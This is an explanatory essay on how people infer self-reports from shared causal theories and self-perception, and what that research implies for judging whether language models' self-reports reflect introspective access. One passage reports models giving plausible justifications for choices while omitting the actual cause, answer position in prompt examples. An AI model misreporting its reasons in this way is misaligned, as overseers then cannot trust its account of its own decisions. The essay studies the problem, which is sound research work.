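# Human self-report as inference, and what it teaches about interpreting AI self-reports

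## What a self-report is and how one can be produced

A self-report is a statement that a person or an AI model makes about its own states, dispositions or reasons. "I have a headache", "I usually refuse" and "I took the job for the money" are all self-reports. Psychologists have studied for decades how people arrive at such statements, and much of their work suggests that people often infer them from general beliefs or from what they have just done, then mistake the inference for direct knowledge of their own minds. Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now also produce self-reports. Developers have a practical reason to care about these reports, because asking a model how it would act takes far less work than testing how it acts.

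In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Gemma-2-9B, to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large payout over a smaller certain one. They then asked the model to describe itself, for example by rating its attitude to risk from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking), or by answering "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" in one word. The training had covered gambles but no self-descriptions, yet Bozoukov and colleagues classed all the test answers as self-aware, their term for a correct description of the trained behaviour. It is much less clear what the model based those answers on.

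### What researchers can see and measure

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It predicts each token from the text so far, using its weights, which are numbers set during training. Each layer of this computation produces intermediate numbers called activations, which are the closest thing a model has to a momentary inner state. Researchers can record activations, and they can also change them while the model runs, which psychologists can hardly do with people's inner states.

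The context window is the text a model works from when it predicts the next token: the instructions, the user's question and whatever the model has already written in that conversation. Talking to a model does not change its weights, so a new conversation starts with no trace of the last one. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) points out that a model given the record of another model's conversation would therefore carry on as if it had written the other model's replies itself.

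Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. Researchers can use it to instil a disposition, so they know in advance the correct answer to questions about that disposition. They still have to verify that the training worked, so they use the model's measured behaviour as the ground truth. They give the model many choices, separately from any questions about itself. From these they calculate either how often it acts a certain way, such as the share of lotteries in which it gambles, or how much importance it gives one factor relative to another, such as noise relative to price when it picks a washing machine.

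Some self-reports are a product of training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 30,000 questions about their own behaviour, with the right answers supplied. A transferred self-report accurately describes a disposition that the model was not trained to report. The gambling model's answer is one example. Another comes from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, in which Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model only on choices made for invented characters with hidden preferences, then asked it in a separate context window how heavily each feature counted. Early in training, the choices already followed the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the reports hardly matched the choices (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. "Self" is used loosely here, since the model describes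 how it chooses in a role.

### Five routes to one answer

At least five processes could lead the gambling model to the word "risk".

*Direct access* would mean that the answer draws on the state it describes, so whatever tilts the model towards gambles also feeds the reply. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a mechanism close to this. They trained another model, Gemma 3 12B, on similar choices without labelling any option as risky, and then examined what the fine-tuning added to the activations. This addition pushed the activations along almost the same line whatever the text, even for a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. In a model trained towards safety, the words closest to that push included "cautious" and "lowering". They also trained a single vector (a fixed list of numbers added to the activations) directly,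 in place of the usual fine-tuning, and it too produced correct self-descriptions.

A single push can therefore explain both the choices and the reports. Whether this counts as access is debatable, because a push towards the concept of risk might make "risk" a likelier answer to many questions, including questions about someone else. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a simpler case of the same problem. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to output the word "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" without first recognizing any state. How much recognition introspection requires is still disputed.

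In a *theory-based report*, a model applies general beliefs about how AI assistants behave to itself, as it would to any other system. It can learn these beliefs from training text, so the report needs no contact with the state it describes. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people explain their own behaviour in much this way, using shared theories about what causes behaviour. If the gambling model relied only on general beliefs about AI assistants, it would probably answer "safety", which is wrong. But a question's wording can suggest a better theory. In one of their questions, Bozoukov and colleagues tell the model that they have fine-tuned it to behave in a particular way when choosing between two lotteries. Even without inside information, a model might well guess that researchers who fine-tune it on such choices are training it to take risks.

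Bozoukov and colleagues do not report the untrained model's score on the same questions, which would show how well guessing does. As the nearest substitute, they took a vector from an unrelated task, writing insecure code, and added it to a model's activations. Only about a tenth of the answers about risk then counted as self-aware. This suggests that the answers are not easy to guess, but it does not replace the missing baseline.

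In *self-perception*, the model reads its own earlier output and concludes what an observer would conclude. If the context window contains ten risky choices the model made, the obvious conclusion is that it favors risk. Comșa and Shanahan tested this with sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words and that the model cannot look up. Google's Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then used it to judge whether the temperature was high or low. It correctly answered "low" after writing a sober fact about large land animals and "high" after writing a line about "relentless hordes".

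Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a patient who reads a thermometer and declares a fever has not introspected. In their tests, models asked to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high sampling temperature, whatever the real setting, and models judged the temperature of their own sentences no better than other models did. A one-word reply such as "risk" leaves little room for self-perception, provided that the context window contains no earlier gambles.

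*Recall* means repeating a self-description learned in training. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is true when GPT-4o outputs it, but Binder and colleagues note that the statement probably comes from fine-tuning data or from the prompt. Training text also contains many human self-descriptions, and a model can reproduce them where they do not fit. For example, Gemini's description of how it had composed a poem for Comșa and Shanahan included reading the poem aloud several times.

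Recall could still explain the gambling model's self-report, even though nobody taught the model a sentence about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out, in discussing a related experiment, that training on choices may also change what a model has stored about its own preferences. When asked later, the model would then retrieve a fact such as "I favour risk" without using the process that makes its choices.

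Finally, the model could make the choice silently and report the result, which Binder and colleagues call *self-simulation*. Asked whether its continuation of a number series would be even or odd, a model could compute the continuation internally, check it and output only "even". The gambling model could likewise work through an imaginary lottery, choose the gamble and reply "risk". People can do something similar. Someone who wonders whether a joke would offend them can imagine hearing it and notice their reaction. Self-simulation can give a model privileged access, an advantage over any outsider who has only the same public information. This access is still indirect, because the model takes a fresh sample of its behaviour rather than examining the disposition behind it.

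### Why a correct answer does not show access

Self-reports inferred from a true theory will also be true. For example, most AI assistants refuse to help with a crime, so a model that applies this general rule to itself will describe its own refusals correctly without consulting its internal states. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found across nine behavioural evaluations that a model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour about as well as its answers to the same questions about itself.

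In terms of probability, a correct answer supports direct access over a rival route only by this ratio:

P(correct answer | direct access) / P(correct answer | rival route)

If both probabilities are 0.95, the ratio is 1, and the correct answer is not evidence for or against access. Even if the only alternative to access is blind guessing, one correct reply to a question with two possible replies at most doubles the odds in favour of access, because guessing succeeds half the time. Rewording the question adds less evidence than it seems to, because a model that guessed right once will tend to give the same answer to every version.

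For this reason, Atkinson and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from grounding. A report is faithful if it matches the behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. A report can be faithful without being grounded. Lindsey's counterfactual test of grounding is whether the description would have changed accordingly if the internal state had been different.

Reversing the planted disposition is a partial version of that test, and Wang and colleagues did train towards safety as well as towards risk. If the answer flips when the training flips, a fixed theory of AI assistants cannot explain it. Asking in a fresh context window rules out self-perception of earlier choices. Neither check rules out recall, self-simulation or direct access, because under each of them the answer would follow the training.

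Agreement between a model's self-report and its behaviour does not show that the two have a common source. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added vectors to the activations of four models while the models played two risk games or answered two questionnaires. Vectors built from descriptions of personality clearly shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but shifted play in none of 40. Vectors built from the models' own choices in a game shifted play in all 16 combinations, but had weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. By combining one vector of each kind, the researchers could move reported and actual risk-taking in the same direction. They could also move them in opposite directions, which worked for 69 to 89% of the pairings built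 for that purpose.

This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that a single vector moved both choices and reports. The training material may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used a variety of scenarios, whereas the vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues took from one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, perhaps because they captured little beyond habits specific to that game. On present evidence, whether choices and reports share a source needs to be established case by case.

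### Contents, dispositions and causes

Self-reports also differ in what they are about, and each kind of object needs its own check.

"I am thinking of bread" reports a current content, something present in processing at that moment. Lindsey tests such reports with concept injection. He adds an activation pattern that represents a concept to the model's internal state, so he knows which concept is there, and then asks whether the model notices anything. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the layer and strength of the injection were well chosen. In a related test, he inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply, and the model afterwards called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations preceding that reply, the model accepted the word as intended.

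A model that says "I usually refuse" is reporting a disposition. A single run can't settle whether the report is true, so we have to measure how often the model refuses over many runs. Singh and colleagues stress that experiments on planted preferences concern stable traits like this one, and leave open whether a model can report the computation behind any one answer. Evidence that a model reports its dispositions accurately is therefore only weak evidence that it can report its current internal states, and vice versa.

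"I chose it because the odds were good" reports a cause, so a researcher has to test it by varying the odds and seeing whether the choice changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the worked examples in a prompt always had the correct option in first position. The models followed the pattern, but when the researchers asked for explanations, the models generally gave other justifications and didn't mention the position. Similarly, if the gambling model takes the gamble as readily at bad odds as at good ones, it could be right that it prefers risk but wrong that it chose the gamble because of the odds.

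Psychologists faced these problems with people long before anyone asked a language model such questions. Do their findings about people apply to systems that learned to talk about themselves largely from human text but work quite differently inside? And which controls from the human experiments should machine-learning researchers adopt before treating an accurate self-report, especially a transferred one, as a sign of access?

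## How people explain their behaviour with shared theories of cause

In the 1960s and 1970s, social psychologists repeatedly found that changing what people believed about a situation could change how much pain from electric shocks they tolerated, or how close those with a fear of snakes would go to a boa constrictor. Their theories held that conscious reasoning produced these changes. Yet when they asked people how painful the shocks were, or how frightened they felt, the experimental group mostly gave the same answers as the control group. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected these results and wrote to the investigators to ask how closely verbal reports had correlated with behaviour. Only three still had the data and could supply the correlations, which were all close to zero.

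Nisbett and Wilson drew three conclusions from this and other evidence:

1. People often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgment, a choice or another response that depends on inference. Sometimes they cannot report that the stimulus was there, that they responded to it, or that any inference took place. Whatever introspective access they have is not enough to make their reports generally correct.
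2. When people report the effect of a stimulus, they may not be consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. They may be judging how plausible a cause the stimulus is, using theories they already held. If it seems plausible they report an influence, and if it doesn't they deny one.
3. Some reports are correct, but even these do not come from direct introspective awareness. They come from a causal theory that happens to be right in the case at hand.

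The claim about correct reports is the boldest of the three, and the evidence supports it much less well than the other two.

Nisbett and Wilson trace these theories to several sources. People learn explicit rules from their culture (a driver stopped because the light was changing) as well as unstated assumptions (flowers please the person who receives them). They also notice which events tend to occur together, though perhaps less reliably than they think. When the stimulus and the response are both unfamiliar, they may pick a cause only because it resembles the effect in meaning. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly dislikes was there. Most such theories may well be true, but people go wrong when they apply one to a case it doesn't fit.

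### Experiments on unnoticed causes

In an experiment that Nisbett ran with Stanley Schachter in 1966, people took a series of steadily stronger electric shocks. Some first took a placebo pill that the experimenters said would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, the symptoms people usually report when shocked. Nisbett and Schachter expected these people to blame the pill for their symptoms and so mind the shocks less. This group took four times as much current as people who had only the shocks to blame.

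The evidence about self-report in this case comes from unpublished interviews, which Nisbett and Wilson describe in a paragraph. The interviewer asked each person in the pill group why he had taken more shock than average. A typical reply was that he used to build radios as a boy and had maybe got used to shocks. The interviewer then asked whether he had thought about the pill, and whether it had occurred to him that it was having physical effects. Only 3 of 12 said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. Finally, the interviewer explained the hypothesis. People typically found it interesting and thought that many others would reason that way, but that they themselves would not.

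The figure of 3 in 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pill may not have affected everyone. If it affected only the three who said so, and the other nine took no more current than the comparison group, the three must have taken about 13 times as much as that group to raise the average to four times. That is hard to believe, so some of the nine were probably wrong about themselves, but we can't tell from the interviews which ones. Some of the denials may also have been true. A man who says he was too worried about the shocks to think about the pill could be describing his thoughts accurately. In that case, the psychologists were wrong to assume that the process was conscious, and he was wrong in his guess about the radios.

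Norman Maier's 1931 experiment gives a sharper test, because he knew which hint had worked. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together in as many ways as they could. Most could not find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After some minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he wandered about the room. People then typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had found it, they said it had just dawned on them or was the only thing left. One participant, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

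When Maier kept pressing his subjects, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Even these reports may not reflect genuine insight, because Maier also tried a decoy. Before showing some people the helpful cue, he twirled a weight on a cord, a cue he had shown to be useless. All of them credited the decoy and denied that the moving cord had helped. A twirling weight resembles the solution more closely than a swaying cord does, so it seems a more plausible cause. Nisbett and Wilson admit that this is one spatial puzzle, and that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

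The researchers ran their own studies on more ordinary judgments, using mostly verbal material. In one, 81 male students memorised pairs of words, some chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. "Ocean–moon" was meant to make "Tide" likelier when the students had to name a detergent. All eight such pairs raised the share of students who gave the intended answer, on average from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs. But when the researchers asked why they had thought of Tide, the students almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

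About a third agreed, when asked directly, that the word pairs had probably had an effect. To check whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of people who reported an influence by the number whom the pair had probably influenced:

people reporting an influence / (people giving the answer with the pair − people giving it without the pair)

The ratio ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight answers. For some words, nobody noticed an effect that was there, and for others, far more people reported an effect than could have felt one.

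The study shows that some students' explanations left out a real cause, but not which students' explanations did. If 20% say "Tide" after seeing the pair and 10% say it without seeing the pair, about half of those who say it after seeing the pair would have said it anyway. For those students, "My mother uses Tide" may be exactly right.

### Stockings, and influences that were not there

Nisbett and Wilson got the idea for the best-known of these studies when they tried to influence shoppers with the smell of garments and noticed that position mattered instead. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried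 glance, as if the interviewer might be mad. A similar study with four different nightgowns and 378 people also found a strong preference for the right-most item.

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may have carried over a habit of holding off on choosing what they see first. If so, the last pair may really have looked better to a shopper by the time she reached it. A shopper who praised its knit would then be reporting what she thought when she chose, omitting only why she thought it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection. It argues that the position of the stockings causes the decision process but isn't part of it, so people who overlook the position have not failed at introspecting on the process. The article adds that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and with retrospection.

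This is a fair objection to using the stockings study to show that introspection in general is untrustworthy. It is a weaker defence of the shoppers' answers, because someone who asks why a shopper chose one pair usually wants to know what would have made her choose another. To answer that, she needed to mention the pair's position.

Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may also have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. But embarrassment cannot explain why people also report influences that did not exist. The researchers had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, with average ratings less than a tenth of a point apart on a seven-point scale.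 Yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact on them.

Group averages are stronger evidence here than they were with the word pairs. If 86% of readers had felt a noticeable increase, the average should have risen, unless the passage put off the remaining few strongly enough to offset it. Politeness might still explain part of the result, because asking whether a passage had an effect can suggest that it should have. In a further study, 90 students watched a documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall outside and some with the projector out of focus. Neither problem lowered their ratings. After the experimenter apologised for the conditions, 55% of the students who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of those who saw the unfocused film said the same of the poor focus, so most of that group were right.

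Wilson and Nisbett (1978), in *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior*, reported four experiments with this general design and called people's reports "highly inaccurate". These studies do not measure how often people are wrong in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson, by their own account, chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. But most of the stimuli they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected not to matter did, so they predicted the effects about as badly as their subjects reported them.

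### Comparing people with observers

Errors show that people can be wrong about causes, but they do not show where the wrong answers come from. To find out, Nisbett and Wilson used an observer comparison, which works in four steps:

1. Vary a fact at random, so that some people see it and others don't. The difference between the two groups' average judgments is the fact's actual effect.
2. Ask the people who made the judgments how much the fact influenced them.
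3. Ask observers, who get only a brief description, how much such a fact would influence such a judgment.
4. Compare both sets of answers with the actual effects, and with each other.

People with useful private information should estimate the actual effects more accurately than observers do. Psychologists had treated a correct report as sufficient for awareness, but Nisbett and Wilson wanted to require that the report also be more accurate than an observer's. Daryl Bem, known for his theory of self-perception, had argued in 1967 that if the person's report and the observer's agree, there is no need to suppose that the person has a private source. The question that Blandfort and Pawar asked language models about "capable AI agents in general" serves the same purpose as step 3.

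Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows built an experiment around this comparison in 1977. Women read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre, with a letter of recommendation and a report of her interview. Nisbett and Bellows varied five things independently. Four were facts about the applicant that each file either included or left out: that she was physically attractive, that she had superb academic credentials, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and that she had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the reader expected to meet her or a different applicant.

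The readers judged how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic she would be to clients' problems, how intelligent she was and how flexible she would be. They then rated how much the facts had influenced each judgment, on a seven-point scale. Observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was quite physically attractive would affect how much they liked her. The correlations below are from Nisbett and Wilson.

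| Judgment | Readers' reports with actual effects | Observers' guesses with actual effects | Readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .98 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | similar to readers' | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | similar to readers' | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | similar to readers' | .77 |

Nisbett and Wilson had predicted this pattern. Everyone knows that good credentials suggest intelligence, so a shared theory should correctly explain judgments of intelligence. The influences on liking are harder to identify. Earlier research had found, for example, that people rate someone more favourably if they expect to meet that person soon, an influence few would think of. Nisbett and Wilson chose the other three judgments "with malice aforethought", expecting common theories to explain them wrongly.

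They call the readers' accuracy on those three judgments "literally nil", but the data are too limited to support that claim. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .14 runs from about −.85 to .91. The experiment gives no sign that the readers knew what had affected their liking, but on its own it cannot show that they didn't.

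### What a tie can show

Readers and observers tied on all four judgments. The tie on intelligence nevertheless means something quite different from the others.

On liking, sympathy and flexibility, readers with useful access to their own judgments could have done much better than the observers, but on average the actual readers did no better. This is evidence against access good enough to improve the reports, though the number of facts was small. On intelligence, the observers already scored .98, so readers would have done about as well as the observers whether they had perfect access or none.

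Agreement between the two groups also carries less information when both are accurate. Two sets of estimates that both follow the truth have to follow each other, wherever they come from. If *S* stands for the readers' reports, *O* for the observers' guesses and *A* for the actual effects, the correlation between reports and guesses cannot fall below this value:

r(S,O) ≥ r(S,A) × r(O,A) − √[(1 − r(S,A)²) × (1 − r(O,A)²)]

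When the two groups' correlations with the actual effects are .94 and .98, the minimum correlation between the groups is .85. So most of the .99 agreement about intelligence was inevitable once both groups were right. For liking, suppose that the observers' correlation with the actual effects was also −.31. The formula would then allow any agreement from −.81 upwards, but the observed figure was .89. Accuracy cannot explain that agreement. Shared mistakes of this kind are the best evidence for a common source. They also appeared in the study of word pairs, where students' reports and observers' predictions were positively correlated with each other but slightly negatively correlated with the actual effects.

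A match between participants' and observers' answers can mean that the participants were following cues in the experiment, that both groups share a theory of cause, or some of each. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, argue that using this similarity as evidence confounds the test. They also argue that the data do not hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, which are cues that let people guess the answer the researcher expects. Both groups in the job-applicant study answered similar questions about the same facts, so any hint in the questions could have moved both groups' answers in the same direction. Psychologists sometimes use a similar comparison to detect such hints, by describing an experiment to people who have not taken part and asking how they would respond.

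A third possibility is that the observers consulted their own reactions. An observer could imagine reading about an attractive applicant and notice whether she warmed to the applicant. MacCoun raises this possibility in *In Search of Introspection* (1983) about his own observers, who read the same descriptions as the people they were judging. Readers and observers would then each be consulting their own private reactions, and would agree because people react alike. This could explain why both groups were equally accurate when accuracy was high. It explains shared errors less well, because an observer who imagined the real reaction correctly should have given the right answer.

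### Averages and individuals

In a 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson's position cannot be falsified. Nisbett and Wilson can count any report in their favour, because they can take a wrong one as evidence that people lack access and a right one as a case where a theory happened to fit.

The charge is only partly fair. Nisbett and Bellows said beforehand which judgment people would report accurately, and the observer comparison could count against the sceptic if subjects did better than observers. But Nisbett and Wilson had a reply even to that. They distinguish the content of the mind, such as sensations, memories, plans and the focus of attention, from the processes that link a stimulus to a response. They say people have private access to content, which will sometimes make them better than an observer at explaining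 what they did. Someone who knows that he loathes strangers who slap him on the back may explain his annoyance better than an outsider would. They count this as superior information about himself and deny that it is access to the process, so in the terms used for models, he has privileged access without direct access.

That may be the right description of the man and the stranger. But Nisbett and Wilson never define "process" precisely enough to establish what would count as access to one. Smith and Miller suspect that "content" ends up meaning whatever people report correctly.

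Their statistical objection is easier to settle. Nisbett and Bellows compared the average report with the average effect, which doesn't show whether each reader knew what had influenced her. The coffee accident might make half the readers like the applicant two points more, because she seems human, and the other half like her two points less, because she seems careless. If every reader reported her own reaction correctly, the average effect and the average report would both be zero, and the averages would not show that the readers knew how the accident had affected them.

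Smith and Miller obtained the original data and compared each reader's reports with that reader's own ratings. They describe the result as "clear evidence" of access. MacCoun summarises it more modestly, saying that the correlations were small but significant, and that readers who called a fact influential tended to be those whose ratings were above average for that fact. The result can also be explained without access. A reader can notice that she gave a high rating, remember that the file mentioned superb credentials, and conclude that the credentials must have impressed her.

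A related complaint is that each reader saw a file either with the coffee accident or without it, never both. Even the researchers could detect the effect only by comparing groups, so it seems harsh to expect one reader to detect it from a single file. Nisbett and Lee Ross answered in 1980 that "life itself has a between design", because we meet one applicant, not two who differ only in whether they spill coffee. They added that people who see both versions can work out the effect by watching their own answers, so a correct report would no longer be evidence of introspection. Both sides have a point. Readers who see only one file would find it hard to use any introspective access they have, but showing them both makes that access hard to distinguish from inference.

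### Testing one person at a time

Later researchers gave each person many cases to judge, so they could calculate what had influenced that person and compare it with the person's own report. MacCoun reviews several of these studies. In 1980 Peter White had people rate how much they would like 32 fictitious characters. On three of five traits, those who reported on their judgments immediately were more accurate than those who reported a week later. The difference disappeared when White averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, which supports Smith and Miller's complaint. Wright and Rip (1981) asked high-school students and their parents to rank hypothetical colleges, and found that people described their own priorities better than their relatives did.

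Studies of mood found the opposite. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, the women's ratings of what had mattered differed widely from the weights that a regression assigned, but nearly matched ratings made by observers. Wilson, Laser and Stone found much the same in 1982, and Wilson and Julie Stone returned to the theme in a 1985 chapter, *Limitations of Self-Knowledge*. However, two months is a long time to remember causes. Someone who has forgotten what affected her mood on a particular day has to rely mostly on theories about what affects mood, even if she could have identified the cause at the time.

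The most informative figures come from Robert Kraut and Steven Lewis (1982), because they measured how much of people's accuracy observers could match. They warned participants in advance that they would have to report what influenced their judgments. According to MacCoun, these reports correlated .42 with the actual influences. When Kraut and Lewis statistically controlled for the guesses of uninformed observers, the correlation fell to .15, still reliably above zero.

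As a rough measure, squaring these correlations shows that the reports account for about 18% of the variation in actual influence, and for about 2% of the variation that remains after controlling for the observers' guesses. Shared knowledge therefore explains most of the reports' accuracy, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect, but not all of it. The small remainder may come from introspection, or from people watching their own ratings, which the observers had not seen.

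MacCoun tried to separate these two by giving his observers more information. His 146 students were either raters or observers. The raters judged how much they would like 32 people described by five traits. Each observer was paired with one rater, read the same descriptions in the same order, listened to a recording of the rater making the judgments and saw every rating. The observer shared the rater's theories and also knew how the rater had behaved, so any advantage for the rater would have to come from something else. Some raters reported on their judgments immediately and others a week later.

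For each person, MacCoun calculated how strongly each of the five traits had affected the liking ratings and correlated these effects with the traits' reported influence. The average accuracy was .35, well above chance. But raters were not reliably more accurate than their observers, and raters who reported immediately were not reliably more accurate than those who waited a week. Some groups had as few as five people, so he could easily have missed an advantage as small as the one Kraut and Lewis found. The traits' effects were also too easy to guess, because attractiveness and extraversion affected liking the most, as most students would have expected. He therefore recommends that future studies use traits whose effects contradict common belief.

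### When the theory makes the judgment

A French experiment complicates the idea that a correct theory is correct by luck. In *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, Beauvois and Cambon (1997) repeated part of the job-applicant study with 96 business students and three of the five facts (the academic record, the spilled coffee and the car accident). They asked half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant, as a personnel director would, and the other half to memorise as many details as possible. Only afterwards did they ask the memorising group to judge her.

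Students who had formed an impression were poor at reporting what had influenced them. Their reports correlated only .25 with the actual effects, measured across 12 combinations of fact and judgment instead of the earlier five. The correlation was .97 for students who had memorised the file.

The memorisers seem to have explained their judgments accurately because they had used the same theory to make them. With no impression of the applicant to draw on, they relied on the common theory for the judgment and again for the explanation. The other correlations suggest this rather than the more obvious explanation, that the memorisers still had the facts in mind and so could see better what they had done with them. Both groups reported much the same influences (.85), so the memorisers did not have better theories. The groups differed in what actually affected their judgments. The effects on the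 memorisers' judgments correlated .85 with the reports of students in the other group, who had judged the applicant differently and were describing themselves.

Nisbett and Wilson describe accurate reports as the "incidentally correct" use of a causal theory, which seems wrong for the memorisers. When a person decides by a rule and then states it, she reports the real cause of her decision, and her report would have been different if she had used a different rule. But an observer who knows the common theory will give the same explanation. Comparing her report with the observer's therefore cannot show whether she remembers following the rule or merely guesses that she did.

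### What survives

The first two conclusions have held up well, provided that "often" and "may" are read in their ordinary sense. People leave out causes that demonstrably affected them and report causes that had no effect, and outsiders who never saw the material make the same mistakes. *Self-knowledge* (Wilson and Dunn, 2004) still maintains that introspection offers no "direct pipeline" to nonconscious mental processes. It lists watching one's own behaviour and seeing oneself through other people's eyes among the better ways to gain self-knowledge.

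The third conclusion, that correct reports never draw on access, has not been established. Testing it requires cases where people are right and observers are wrong, but in Nisbett and Wilson's main evidence about correct reports, the two groups were about equally accurate (.94 and .98). Kraut and Lewis found a small advantage for people reporting on themselves that shared theory does not explain. Nisbett and Wilson also did not claim to have shown that people could *never* report a process accurately. They acknowledge that nobody in their studies was interrupted mid-process, told to pay attention to it or coached in how to describe it. Studies in which people think aloud while they work, or state the weight they give to each factor in a decision, come closer to those conditions.

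They also did not intend their argument to cover everything people say about themselves. They accept that a person knows his current sensations, focus of attention and plans better than any observer does. The shopper who was wrong about why she picked the right-most stockings could still be trusted to say which pair she preferred, or that her feet hurt.

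## How people and models infer attitudes from what they have done

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, set out in 1967 and extended in 1972, holds that people learn their own attitudes partly by noticing what they do and in what circumstances. Bem was questioning even the idea, which Nisbett and Wilson later accepted, that people know their own preferences better than any observer does. In his example, a man is asked whether he likes brown bread and replies that he must, because he is always eating it. His wife could give the same answer on the same evidence.

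Bem argued that people infer their attitudes from their behavior, as an observer would, only to the extent that their internal cues are weak, ambiguous or hard to interpret. Someone with a bad toothache does not need to notice that he is holding his jaw to know that he is in pain. The theory therefore applies best to mild or unformed attitudes, and it is consistent with people sometimes having direct access to their states.

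Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin tested this condition in 1981. They separated people with well-defined views on the environment from people with poorly defined ones, then asked them questions that brought different behaviour to mind. Some questions were easy to say yes to, such as "Have you ever recycled?", and others were hard, such as "Do you always recycle?" Among people with poorly defined views, those asked the easier questions later described themselves as much more pro-environment than those asked the harder ones. The questions hardly affected people with well-defined views.

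People can also infer their attitudes from behaviour that no one else can see. In 2010 Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich found that people took a wandering mind as a sign that a task bored them, unless something drew their attention to another cause. An observer cannot see a mind wander, so a person who reasons this way could describe their own boredom better than an observer could, even though they are only inferring it.

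### One dollar or twenty

Bem based his case on a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Students spent an hour on tedious tasks, such as repeatedly giving 48 pegs a quarter turn. The researchers then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, the students paid $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did.

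Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. A student paid $20 to mislead someone has a good reason for having done it, but a student paid $1 does not, and can ease the discomfort by deciding that the tasks were not so bad.

Bem thought the discomfort was unnecessary. Anyone who hears a man praise a task for $20 will discount the praise, because the money explains it. If he got only $1, he probably meant it. On Bem's theory, the student reads his own behaviour in just this way. To show that the behaviour and the payment contain enough information to produce the result, Bem ran the experiment again on observers:

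1. He described the tasks in neutral terms to all of them. A control group then estimated how much a student who had done the tasks enjoyed them.
2. The other observers heard a recording of the student telling the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were. Bem told some that he had received $1, and others $20.
3. These observers also estimated how much the student had really enjoyed the tasks.

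The average ratings, on a scale from −5 to +5, were:

| | No payment or praise | $1 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' own ratings | −0.45 | 1.35 | −0.05 |
| Observers' estimates | −1.56 | 0.52 | −1.96 |

The observers guessed too low throughout, but they reproduced the gap between $1 and $20, and even exaggerated it.

This shows that a student could have reached his rating by observing himself, but not that he did. Even if the students felt discomfort, changed their minds and then reported the new attitude by direct access, observers with a sound theory of how money affects sincerity would still have predicted the pattern. The same problem arose in the job-applicant study when readers and observers were both right about intelligence.

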